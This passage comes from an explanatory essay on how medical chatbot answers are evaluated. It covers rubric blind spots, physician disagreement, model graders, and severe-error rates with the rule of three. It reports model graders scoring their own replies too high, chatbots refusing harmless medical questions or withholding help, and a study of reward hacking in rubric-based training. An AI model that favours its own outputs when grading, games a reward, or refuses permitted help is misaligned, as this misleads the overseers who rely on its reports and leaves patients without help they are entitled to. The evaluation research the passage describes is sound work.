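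Experts can list more of the dangers in advance when the field is narrow. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a lung cancer guideline to generate about seven safety criteria per question, each describing a mistake to penalise. Listing the dangers is harder for a general chatbot, whose users may ask about lung cancer, a rash or a dead tooth.

### Errors that add something

Most rubrics also mainly check for things a good answer should contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models trained on rubric scores, reports that 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria check whether something is present and 22.5% check whether something is absent. An answer that includes all the right advice but adds a false diagnosis can still meet every criterion of the first kind. This fits the table above, where extra diagnoses and invented evidence rank near the bottom.

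In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) found a similar weakness using cruder edits. They took answers that a grader had already scored and reversed statements, deleted sentences, or added irrelevant text. Reversing statements lowered HealthBench scores sharply. Adding irrelevant text had much less effect. On HealthBench and a general-purpose test, they often had to change more than 35% of the sentences this way to lower the score by a quarter.

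The result for reversed statements is compatible with that of Farrow and colleagues because the two experiments differ in scale. Reversing many sentences will eventually change something that a criterion mentions, but a single wrong dose usually won't. Rubrics can therefore detect a chatbot that is wrong throughout, which few current chatbots are, and still miss one whose only error is a misplaced decimal point.

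Developers also use rubric scores to train models, so this weakness affects training as well as testing. If a rubric doesn't deduct points for a mistake, training on its scores doesn't teach the model to avoid that mistake.

### Two remedies and their false alarms

Farrow and colleagues tried two ways of catching more errors. First, they told the grader what to look for by turning each of their 13 error types into a criterion worth −7 points. They applied all 13 criteria to the original and altered HealthBench answers. The matching criteria caught 90.6% of the planted cases of invented evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of wrong treatment. Errors in doses (30.8%) and thresholds (16.7%) remained hard to catch, and the criterion for omissions caught only 2.2%.

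For under-triage, the figure was 43.6%, worse than with the physicians' own rubrics. If the criterion is only "recommends waiting when the condition requires medical attention," the grader has to decide whether the condition is urgent, whereas a physician can specify in the criterion that this patient needs an ambulance.

The new criteria also penalised answers with no planted errors. The one about failing to ask for information applied to about 45% of the original answers, and the others applied to fewer than 2%. However, the grader could not reliably tell real studies from invented ones. When the team replaced the invented studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader still classified 29 of them as fabricated, sometimes on the grounds that 2026 was in the future. It also rejected eight of ten real studies from before 2024. A chatbot could therefore lose points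 for correctly citing the latest research.

The second remedy was to check the answer against outside evidence. The team used a simplified version of SAFE, a fact-checking method from Google DeepMind. GPT-4.1 splits the answer into claims, about 32 on average, turns each into a web search, and checks whether the results support it. The team ran this on 380 pairs that had tied on rubric score, excluding errors of omission because omitted text contains no claim to check.

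The method caught about 78% of the planted errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged 55.3% of the original answers when the team ran the same check on the original wording. It identified the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those. It was especially good at catching wrong doses and invented evidence.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 answers contain a dangerous error. The checker would flag about 16 of those 20 and about 540 of the 980 sound answers, so a physician reviewing the flags would read about 35 answers for each real error. This assumes that every flag on the original answers was a false alarm, but some may have been correct, because nobody had verified those answers. Better sources would probably also help. The team considered a more thorough tool that searches a library of medical texts, but it split each answer into about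 170 claims and cost more than they could afford.

### How far the findings reach

The errors in this experiment were artificial. A chatbot that really mistakes a heart attack for indigestion will probably also recommend the wrong treatment, leave out the warning signs and suggest waiting, so a rubric has several chances to catch the error. With one small planted edit, it has only one or two. Rubrics may therefore catch natural errors more often than they caught the planted ones, at least when the errors come in clusters. But a wrong dose in an otherwise excellent answer would look much like a planted error. It seems to have mattered little which model planted the errors, since the HealthBench result stayed between 0.599 and 0.611 across three different models.

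The original answers also came from a language model, and no clinician had confirmed that they were free of errors. If an original already failed the relevant criterion, the planted error could not lower its score on that criterion, so the resulting tie does not show that the rubric cannot detect the error. For the HealthBench figures, the team used only 500 of the 5,000 conversations because of cost, but the sample had about the same mix of general and specific criteria as the full test.

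The paired AUROC differed somewhat depending on which model gave the answers. It was 0.608 for o3, 0.621 for the Chinese model Kimi K3, and 0.664 for OpenBioLLM-70B, an older medical model that scored only 18.5% on the HealthBench sample. Answer length explains part of the difference, because errors in longer answers more often went unnoticed. The pattern suggests that rubrics may be least sensitive to errors in answers from the models that score best, but three models are too few to be sure.

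None of this shows how often chatbots make such errors. A rubric that misses wrong doses does little harm if the chatbot never gives one, but the rubric's score can't show that the chatbot's doses are always right.

### What a met criterion proves

A criterion marked as met shows at most that one statement about the answer is true. If the criterion is "tells him to call an ambulance now", that is valuable information about the man with chest pain, but it doesn't show whether the answer's advice about aspirin was safe. A penalty that the grader doesn't apply is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the answer avoided one mistake a physician had thought of.

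Some criteria bundle several requirements together, so the score doesn't show which ones an answer met. If a criterion requires recommending an ambulance *or* a same-day appointment, an answer can meet it with either. If it requires an explanation *and* a warning, an answer that gives only the warning earns nothing. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split such criteria and graded the same answers again, which changed HealthBench Professional scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations. The six models they compared stayed in the same order, so the flaw matters less for choosing between models than for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

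The grader's verdicts may also depend too little on the content of the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion without changing the answer. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some of the unchanged verdicts could be right, since an answer that never mentions ibuprofen meets neither "tells the user to stop ibuprofen" nor "tells the user to continue it". But the researchers expected every verdict to change, and had checked the rewritten criteria by hand.

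The first premise is therefore false as a general claim. It is closest to true for under-triage on HealthBench, where the physicians anticipated the danger and wrote criteria for it, and it is false for doses and thresholds on all three tests. A developer who wants to show that a chatbot gives correct doses would have to check each drug's doses against a reference that lists them.

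## Whether graders agree on what a safe answer is

The second premise is that two competent graders would give the same answer the same score. Suppose a chatbot tells the man with chest pain, "If the tightness gets worse or hasn't gone in half an hour, call an ambulance." One physician might decide this meets the criterion "tells him to call an ambulance now", because the tightness has already lasted forty minutes. Another might decide it doesn't, because the man could read it as permission to wait another half hour. The criterion is worth 10 of the 26 points, so this disagreement alone would change the answer's score by 38 percentage points.

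### How often physicians disagree

To check its model grader, OpenAI had physicians grade thousands of replies and published their verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians. For each verdict, a physician marked one criterion as "met" or "not met" by one reply. The verdicts cover 29,511 pairs of criterion and reply, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

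Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of verdicts. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two people marking cases as met at random at that rate would disagree on only about 35%. Disagreement is proportionally highest for "not met" verdicts, which are the ones that matter for safety. In 100 cases, a physician marks about 23 as not met, and the 22.5% disagreement rate implies that a second physician would agree on only about 12 of those, or about half.

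Doctors disagree about as often in other studies. Borgohain and Mariathas cite one in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, and 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items.

Disagreement varied only moderately with the subject of the criterion, from 19.2% for hedging to 30.0% for seeking context. Emergency referrals had the second-highest rate, 25.8%. These figures cover only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations. Physicians may well agree more often on something as specific as "tells the user to stop taking ibuprofen".

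### Where the variation lies

Borgohain and Mariathas tested two possible explanations for the disagreement. Some physicians may be harsh and others lenient, or a few badly worded criteria may cause most of the disagreement. They used a variance decomposition, which estimates how much of the variation in verdicts is associated with the physician and how much with the criterion.

Differences in how harshly physicians grade explained little of the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and the criterion accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. The other 81.8% was specific to the individual case.

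The 81.8% includes both physicians reading the same reply differently and real differences between replies. The calculation had no separate term for the case, so the figure is whatever remained after the first two terms. If one reply sends the man to hospital and another doesn't, physicians should give the two replies different verdicts, and that difference adds to the 81.8% even if all the physicians agree.

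Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed disagreement directly. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably. A developer therefore can't fix the disagreement by dismissing a few graders or rewriting a few criteria.

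Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so when they disagreed, the data can't show who was right or which verdict most physicians would have given. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data also can't distinguish a firm difference of opinion from a slip. Slips could be common, since in another biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same atypia slide again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

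### Missing information

Physicians might disagree most where the medical evidence is unclear. For 8,526 of the cases, HealthBench records whether physicians considered the conversation uncertain and why. Some conversations were ambiguously worded or lacked information that the user could have supplied. Others were uncertain only because medicine has no settled answer.

| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
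|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% |

Missing information multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55, while true medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This makes sense if physicians can agree that a good answer admits that the evidence is mixed. But if a user writes only "my chest feels tight", one physician may want the chatbot to ask questions first, while another may want it to assume the worst and send the user to hospital.

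Test designers could reduce some of this disagreement by writing fuller conversations, although the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation. Fuller conversations would also make the test less like a real consultation, where people often leave out details.

### What a macro F1 of 0.709 means

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, as measured by a statistic called macro F1. Simple percentage agreement would be misleading. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, points out that a grader that marks every criterion as "met" scores well when most criteria are met. On the HealthBench data, such a grader would agree with physicians 77% of the time.

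Macro F1 treats the two verdicts separately:

*F1 for "not met"* = 2 × cases both marked "not met" ÷ (cases the grader marked "not met" + cases the physician marked "not met")

*Macro F1* = average of F1 for "not met" and F1 for "met"

A perfect grader scores 1. A grader that marks every case as "met" scores 0 for "not met" and 0.87 for "met", which averages about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. If GPT-4.1 and a physician each marked 23 of 100 cases as "not met", that score would mean that about 13 of the 23 were the same cases.

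*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against one another. *JHealthBench-L* found the opposite order on a smaller set of 52 conversations, with model graders at 0.667 to 0.674 and physicians at 0.728. Overall, model graders agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

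Agreement between a grader and physicians doesn't show that either is right. When two physicians disagree about a case, any verdict matches one of them, so a grader that picked a side at random would look as good as a typical physician on those cases. Two physicians who agree may both have overlooked the same thing, such as a wrong dose that no criterion mentions. A new grader could also agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still miss more emergencies than they do, if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere.

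Physicians' disagreement limits any grader's score, as Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, but it probably isn't the only obstacle. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five newer models as graders, including Claude Opus 5.5, and left out the cases on which physicians had tied. Most cases were graded by two physicians, so the physicians had agreed on nearly all the remaining ones. The five models' majority verdict still reached only 0.681. The models used little or no reasoning, so they might do better with more.

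### A jury of models against clinicians

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a large set of medical tests from Stanford, averaged the ratings of a jury of three language models. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no better than chance, was 0.47 between the jury and clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. Bedi and colleagues concluded that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians.

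The jury scored higher than the clinicians overall, but 56 answers are weak evidence for that. The 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so its true score could plausibly be almost anything from useless to good. The jury did worse than the clinicians on the 31 answers from one test (0.31 against 0.46) and better on the 25 from the other (0.63 against 0.52). BERTScore, which only measures how similar a text is to a reference answer, also scored higher than the clinicians overall, at 0.44.

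Borgohain and Mariathas think the jury's small lead reflects consistency rather than better judgement. An average of three ratings varies less than one clinician's rating, and ratings that vary less tend to agree better with everyone else's.

### When the models agree and the clinician doesn't

Han and Kim also tried to make their graders more consistent by having a model rewrite the parts of each rubric that the graders disagreed on most. On a test of news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale that corrects for chance, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On HealthBench, the rewriting improved neither kind of agreement.

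Model graders can also all accept replies that a physician would reject. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would notice the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. Two independent clinicians and four model graders then judged 50 of the replies. The stricter clinician accepted 52% and the other 70%, and the model graders accepted between 66% and 84%. All four model graders accepted 31 of the replies, and the stricter clinician rejected eight of those.

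Fifty replies is a small sample, and some of the shortened messages were still answerable. The more lenient clinician's grades were also close to those of three of the four models. Still, where the models disagreed with the stricter clinician, they had mostly accepted replies that the clinician considered overconfident.

GPT-5.5 was the most lenient grader overall, and it was even more lenient with its own replies. It judged 14% of them overconfident, while the other three models judged 30% of them overconfident. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this kind of favouritism across all of HealthBench in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. After adjusting for each grader's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 too high and a small Google model scored itself nearly 11 points too high, while Llama models did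 not favour themselves. They used the majority vote of five models as the reference because no physician had graded these replies.

The bias was stronger for penalties than for positive criteria, and especially strong for criteria about emergency referrals. A four-point bonus is about as large as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor on HealthBench Professional. Pombal and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1, but a company that uses its own model to grade its models should rule out this bias.

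### Preferred answers and safe answers

Instead of using rubrics, some developers show clinicians two answers and ask which is better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such preferences indicate safety. It uses data from MOOVE, an online platform where more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy, where −1 or −2 means a clinically meaningful failure.

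The best evidence comes from about 5,200 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both:

| Quality | Preferred answer rated better | Same rating | Preferred answer rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When clinicians rated one answer as safer, they preferred it 93% of the time, though they may have rated it as safer because they had chosen it. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46.0% of comparisons the preferred answer was no safer than the other. Nearly all of those were ties on safety, and many may have involved two safe answers.

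A preference doesn't show how safe the preferred answer was, because a clinician who sees two dangerous replies still has to pick one. The model that clinicians preferred most, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, received a −1 or −2 for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Length, clarity and completeness also predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three surface features, but that label seems wrong for completeness, because an answer that omits a warning sign is unsafe.

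The paper's claim about whole models is weaker. It reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the figures in its table give about −0.06, or practically no relationship. The text also describes some of the most preferred models as having negative average scores, while the table shows positive ones. The models were also tested on different cases. Those that can read images received more heart tracings, on which they often failed, so a high failure rate may reflect harder cases. These data can show that a model's popularity is no evidence of its safety, but not that the models clinicians like best are more dangerous.

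### What averaging cancels

A rubric score averages thousands of verdicts, so random errors cancel, as when one physician is too strict about one answer and another is too lenient about the next. If graders tossed a coin for each of the roughly 50,000 decisions in a HealthBench run, the share of criteria marked as met would nearly always be within half a percentage point of 50%.

The same example shows the limit of the argument, because that very stable score would contain no information about the answers. Averaging makes a score repeatable, and a repeatable score can be wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the arithmetic. If *t* is the true share of criteria met, then:

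*Expected share marked as met* = *a* × *t* + *b* × (1 − *t*)

Here *a* is the share of met criteria that the grader correctly marks as met, and *b* is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as met by mistake. With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.3, a chatbot that truly meets 40% of the criteria appears to meet 54%, and one that meets 90% appears to meet 84%. Grading more conversations does not reduce either error.

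In this example the better chatbot still scores higher, although the gap shrinks from 50 points to 30. Rubric scores can therefore be useful for comparing models even when individual verdicts are unreliable. As *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains, the comparison works only if the grader is equally accurate for both models. A grader that favours one of them can create a gap where there is none.

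Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that one model's repeated votes tended to be wrong together, so formulas that assume independent errors misjudged the accuracy of juries made up of those votes. Pombal and colleagues found that a jury of different models reduced favouritism but did not remove it.

Physicians' disagreements can also be systematic. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers about mental health using the same instructions. Their ratings agreed poorly, with intraclass correlations of 0.09 to 0.30. Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach to care that led to different ratings. Averaging their ratings gives a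 compromise that depends on which psychiatrists took part.

A developer who knew *a* and *b* could correct the score, but estimating them requires verdicts known to be right. For many HealthBench cases, the only verdicts come from two physicians who disagree. The second premise is therefore good enough for many comparisons between models, but too weak to support a claim that a particular answer, or a particular percentage of answers, is safe.

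Clinicians can agree much better on a narrower question. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians used a scheme made for rating how a chatbot handles suicide risk. Each rated the same 90 simulated conversations on five aspects, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77. A developer could write a similar scheme for chest pain, stating which symptoms require an ambulance and whether "call if it gets worse" counts as a safe answer.

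## What an average score says about severe harm

The third premise is that a chatbot with a high average score seldom gives an answer that could kill or permanently injure someone. This could be false even if rubrics caught every dangerous error and graders always agreed, because high scores on other answers can offset low scores on dangerous ones.

### How good points pay for a dangerous one

The usual formula allows strengths to offset a severe failure at two levels. Within one answer, points for plain words and sensible questions can outweigh the failure to advise calling an ambulance, which is how the thorough answer to the man with chest pain earned 62%. Scores are then averaged across answers, so good replies to other people can outweigh a dreadful reply to him.

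Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 people. The first scores 60% on every answer. The second scores 61% on 990 answers and 0% on the other ten, which tell people having heart attacks to sleep it off. The second has the higher average, 60.4%, so a developer who went by average score alone would release it, even though its advice could kill ten people.

A single answer barely changes a chatbot's average score. If its score on one conversation drops from 100 to 0, the average falls by 0.02 points on HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations, and by 0.19 points on HealthBench Professional, which has 525. By comparison, changing the grader moved one system's HealthBench Professional score by about 3 points.

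A chatbot with a higher average score may well make fewer dangerous errors, since both depend on knowing medicine. But the formula doesn't guarantee this, and several teams have written scoring rules meant to keep points earned elsewhere from offsetting a dangerous error.

### Zeros, thresholds and separate flags

*GAPS*, the lung cancer test by Chen and colleagues, has the strictest rule. It sorts errors into four levels: irrelevant text, mistakes that don't change the advice, advice that is worse than the best available, and critical errors such as a contraindicated drug or a wrong dose. Errors at the first three levels lower the score. A critical error sets the score for that question to zero, however good the rest of the answer is.

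Like a penalty, the rule works only for errors listed in the rubric, and each question has about two listed critical errors on average. If the rubric for the man with chest pain listed "recommends a routine appointment" as a critical error, the thorough answer would score 0% instead of 62%.

Overriding the average with a zero also makes the grader's mistakes more serious. *HandsOnAid* (2026), a study of an offline first-aid assistant, uses twelve similar overrides, including one for giving food or water to an unconscious person. An answer that triggers one scores at most 1 out of 5. Four language models judged one version of the assistant on 41 questions. Nine answers were flagged by at least one judge, but only two by all four. In an ordinary average, a disagreement like that would change the score by a few points, but with an override it determines whether the answer passes. *GAPS* takes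 a majority vote of three models, whose verdicts matched those of five senior clinicians 90% of the time.

An excellent answer with one wrong dose scores zero, the same as an answer that is wrong throughout, so a model that averages 45% could be mediocre everywhere or very good but with frequent critical errors. Chen and colleagues therefore report how often models made the listed errors. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, made 3.3% of the listed critical errors on questions of simple fact and 25% on the hardest questions, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed near zero. The test has only seven questions at the hardest level, so the 25% is probably 4 errors out of a possible 16.

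ClinConsensus, the Chinese test with a threshold of 10 criteria out of 30, has no such protection against a single critical error. An answer that met 29 criteria and failed only the criterion "tells him to call an ambulance now" would score 20/21, or 95%.

The ten-criterion threshold also has drawbacks. An answer that meets nine criteria scores zero, the same as one that meets none, and Zheng and colleagues found that 2,608 answers, nearly a tenth of the total, met eight or nine. They set the threshold at the average for physicians' own answers, but the median physician's answer met only nine, so at least half of those answers would score zero. The 11 models also ranked the same under this rule as under a plain average. Zheng and colleagues say that ten criteria is not a universal threshold for clinical safety.

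A simpler approach is to keep the average and count dangerous errors separately. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures apart from the score so that they stay visible. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also has the test's designers write a safety key for each case before anyone sees the answers. The key separates mandatory requirements from optional advice and lists acceptable alternatives. The critical-error flag depends on this key, whatever the numerical score.

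Separate flags seem the best of these rules, because a reader can see both that a chatbot scored 65% and that it made three critical errors in 525 cases. But two numbers don't produce a ranking, and a company can advertise one and leave out the other. The flags' value also depends on what they cover. In the health check-up rubric, the medical safety criterion judges only harmful statements, while omissions lower the marks for accuracy and usefulness. A safety count that leaves out omissions could miss most of the danger, according to the largest study of severe errors in AI medical advice.

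### How often severe errors occur

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts how many answers contain a severe error, rather than awarding points for good answers. A 2026 update added newer models.

The test, called NOHARM, uses electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a real patient. The team selected 100 of 16,399 such exchanges at Stanford Health Care, ten in each of ten specialties, and removed identifying details. The questions still have the missing information and distracting details of real ones. Physicians also wrote ten variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

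For each case, the team listed an average of about 42 actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine culture, starting a particular antibiotic or sending the patient to the emergency department. Language models suggested the actions and physicians reviewed them. A panel of 29 board-certified physicians, including 23 specialists, then rated the actions, with three physicians rating each one. Their nine-point scale combined whether the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm with how serious the harm would be under World Health Organization definitions. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings were within two points of one another 95.5% of the time.

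An answer can recommend an inappropriate action, which is an error of commission, or leave out an appropriate one, which is an error of omission. Under the rule described in the study's first version, an error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe. A language model checks which of the listed actions each answer recommends, and a case counts as severe if the answer contains at least one severe error.

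Across 20 recent language models and four clinical tools, the share of cases with a severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates, with no reliable difference among them. Every model did worse on the variants, although the right advice had not changed.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Omissions are hard to notice because an answer can leave out an essential test and still be accurate in every sentence. Their frequency also weakens the case for relying on penalties, which mostly deduct points for something an answer contains.

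An average score can hide errors of commission just as well. In one of the study's cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma turned blue and had unstable blood pressure after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, drugs to dampen the reaction, and a check of her vital signs every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, but a rubric could easily have given it points for each precaution.

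In the study's first version, neither public benchmark scores nor a model's age, size or use of step-by-step reasoning reliably predicted how safe its advice was, as measured by NOHARM. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and a medical rubric is closer to NOHARM's subject than a test of general intelligence is. Rubric scores may therefore predict severe errors somewhat better, but a developer would have to show that they do.

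### An unsafe answer and an injured patient

A rate of 24.6% means that in about a quarter of cases, physicians judged that severe harm could follow if a doctor did exactly what the answer recommended and nothing more. It does not mean that the model would injure a quarter of patients.

Several things can prevent that harm. The doctor may order the missing test anyway, or notice that a recommended drug is wrong for this patient. The patient may not have the disease that the test would have found. Wu and colleagues say their rates describe answers to a selected set of cases, not real clinical events.

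The choice of cases could have raised or lowered the figures. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, so simpler questions would probably produce fewer errors. But most were not urgent, and errors about a heart attack do damage faster than errors about a rash. The intended reader in NOHARM is also a doctor. The man with chest pain lacks the training to fill in what the chatbot leaves out, so the same omission could be more dangerous for him. Measuring how often unsafe answers injure people requires studies that follow them afterwards.

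### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose a developer does count severe errors separately and finds none in 525 cases. The true rate could still be well above zero.

Surgeons faced this problem when keyhole surgery spread and some reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a rule that James Hanley had published in 1983. If none of *n* patients has had an event, its true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. The rule holds when *n* is more than about 30.

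The derivation is short. If the true rate of severe errors is *p* and the cases are independent, then:

*Chance of no severe errors in n cases* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*Highest plausible rate* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

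If a chatbot makes no severe errors in 525 cases, the upper limit on its severe error rate is 0.57% at 95% confidence, or about 1 in 175. A chatbot that makes a severe error with one person in 500 would still get through 525 cases without one about 35% of the time. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 cases without a severe error, which is about 57 times the size of HealthBench Professional.

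Before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, physicians checked a larger sample of 6,924 responses and faulted roughly 28. If none of those 28 contained a severe error, and the physicians missed none in the rest, the upper limit on the rate of severe errors would be about 1 in 2,300.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that people have wrongly taken the rule of three to mean that a future sample will contain at most three events. If the true rate were at the 0.57% limit, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of four or more severe errors in the next 525 conversations.

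It also assumes that the tasks are independent. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and a model that handles one version well tends to handle the others well. The standard adjustment is to divide the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of versions per case and *r* measures how similar their results are. Wu and colleagues put *r* between 0.5 and 0.85, which makes the 1,100 tasks equivalent to about 116 to 183 independent ones. A model with a perfect record on all 1,100 could therefore still have a severe-error rate of 1.6% to 2.6%.

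This limit also assumes that the grader detects every severe error. If it detects only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*). Oxford researchers planted wrong doses in HealthBench answers, and about 30% of those doses changed the score. If a grader detected 30% of severe errors, 525 apparently clean cases would be consistent with a severe error rate as high as 1.9%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 100,000 such cases.

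A developer can test far fewer conversations by focusing on those where severe errors are most likely. Suppose that one health conversation in 100 concerns an emergency and that severe errors can happen only in those. If the chatbot handled 300 varied emergencies without a severe error, its severe error rate would be at most about 1% in emergencies, or 1 in 10,000 across all conversations. This would be a reasonable test for under-triage, but it would leave out wrong doses, which can occur in ordinary conversations. The man whose chest pain is an emergency would also still face a risk of up to about 1 in 100.

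### Forty million people a day

Whether 1 in 10,000 is rare depends partly on how many people ask. Every day, 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health. The table shows how many severe errors each clean record would still allow if each of them asked one question.

| Independent cases, no severe errors | Highest plausible rate | Severe errors a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200,000 |
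| 525 | 0.57% | 229,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 24,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4,000 |

The last column is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can mislead when used in further calculations, and recommends using everything known about the likely rate instead. The true number could be far lower, because many of the 40 million want to know what a lab abbreviation means, and a wrong answer to that will rarely hurt anyone. Severe errors are also only potential injuries, as they are on NOHARM.

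Still, the table shows why a test large enough to rank chatbots can be too small to show that one is safe. A few hundred conversations are enough to detect a difference of several points between two averages. An error that happens once in 10,000 answers will probably not appear in them, but at this scale it would happen thousands of times a day.

### Compared with what?

A defender of medical chatbots could object that no source of medical advice would pass such a test. Doctors make severe errors too, and many people who ask a chatbot have no doctor to ask. On this view, chatbots should be compared with the care those people would otherwise get.

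To address this objection, Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctor did nothing in any of the 100 cases, 37% of them would have potential for severe harm. The worst model's rate was lower, at 24.6%.

The researchers also compared models with physicians, using the same rubric and automatic grader for both. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians in the United States each wrote plans for six of the cases: two with ordinary resources such as web search, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but they often left out good suggestions the AI had made and still scored below many AI systems working alone.

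The score in that comparison combines the share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate with the share of needed care that the plan included. A severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one, but the score is still a kind of average, so it shows who wrote better plans overall and only indirectly who made fewer severe errors. As on other rubrics, physicians may also have left routine steps unwritten, although they had nearly the same instructions as the models. The study's first version included a smaller comparison, with ten physicians and 30 cases, that measured harm. Wu and colleagues concluded from it that some models may already write safer plans than generalists with conventional tools.

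The objection also applies to excessive caution. A chatbot could avoid nearly every error of commission by refusing to answer or by sending everyone to hospital, but either approach can hurt people. *LiveMedBench* (2026) therefore counts it as an error to refuse a harmless medical question or to recommend the emergency department for a minor complaint. In *HandsOnAid*, an answer that only tells the user to call the emergency services can't score above 2 out of 5, because problems such as bleeding need treatment before the ambulance arrives.

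*IatroBench* (2026) measures the harm from withheld help on a scale from 0 to 4. One scenario involved harm reduction, which means making a risky activity less dangerous for people who will do it anyway. In that scenario, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts and Anthropic's Opus averaged 0.0. But GPT-5.2 scored 0.0 in several other scenarios, so the problem was confined to certain subjects.

More caution also doesn't always make advice safer. The first version of *First, do NOHARM* used different instructions to make models recommend more or fewer actions. Recommending more actions made GPT-5 safer, because it had been leaving out ones that patients needed, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended many, less safe. NOHARM probably understates the downsides of recommending too much, since its raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not expense or crowded emergency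 departments.

The comparison with doing nothing is a weak defence, though. None of the patients in NOHARM's cases faced that alternative, because each had a doctor who had already written to a specialist. Doing nothing may be the realistic alternative for someone waiting months for an appointment, but someone who skips a visit because of an AI's advice would otherwise have seen a doctor.

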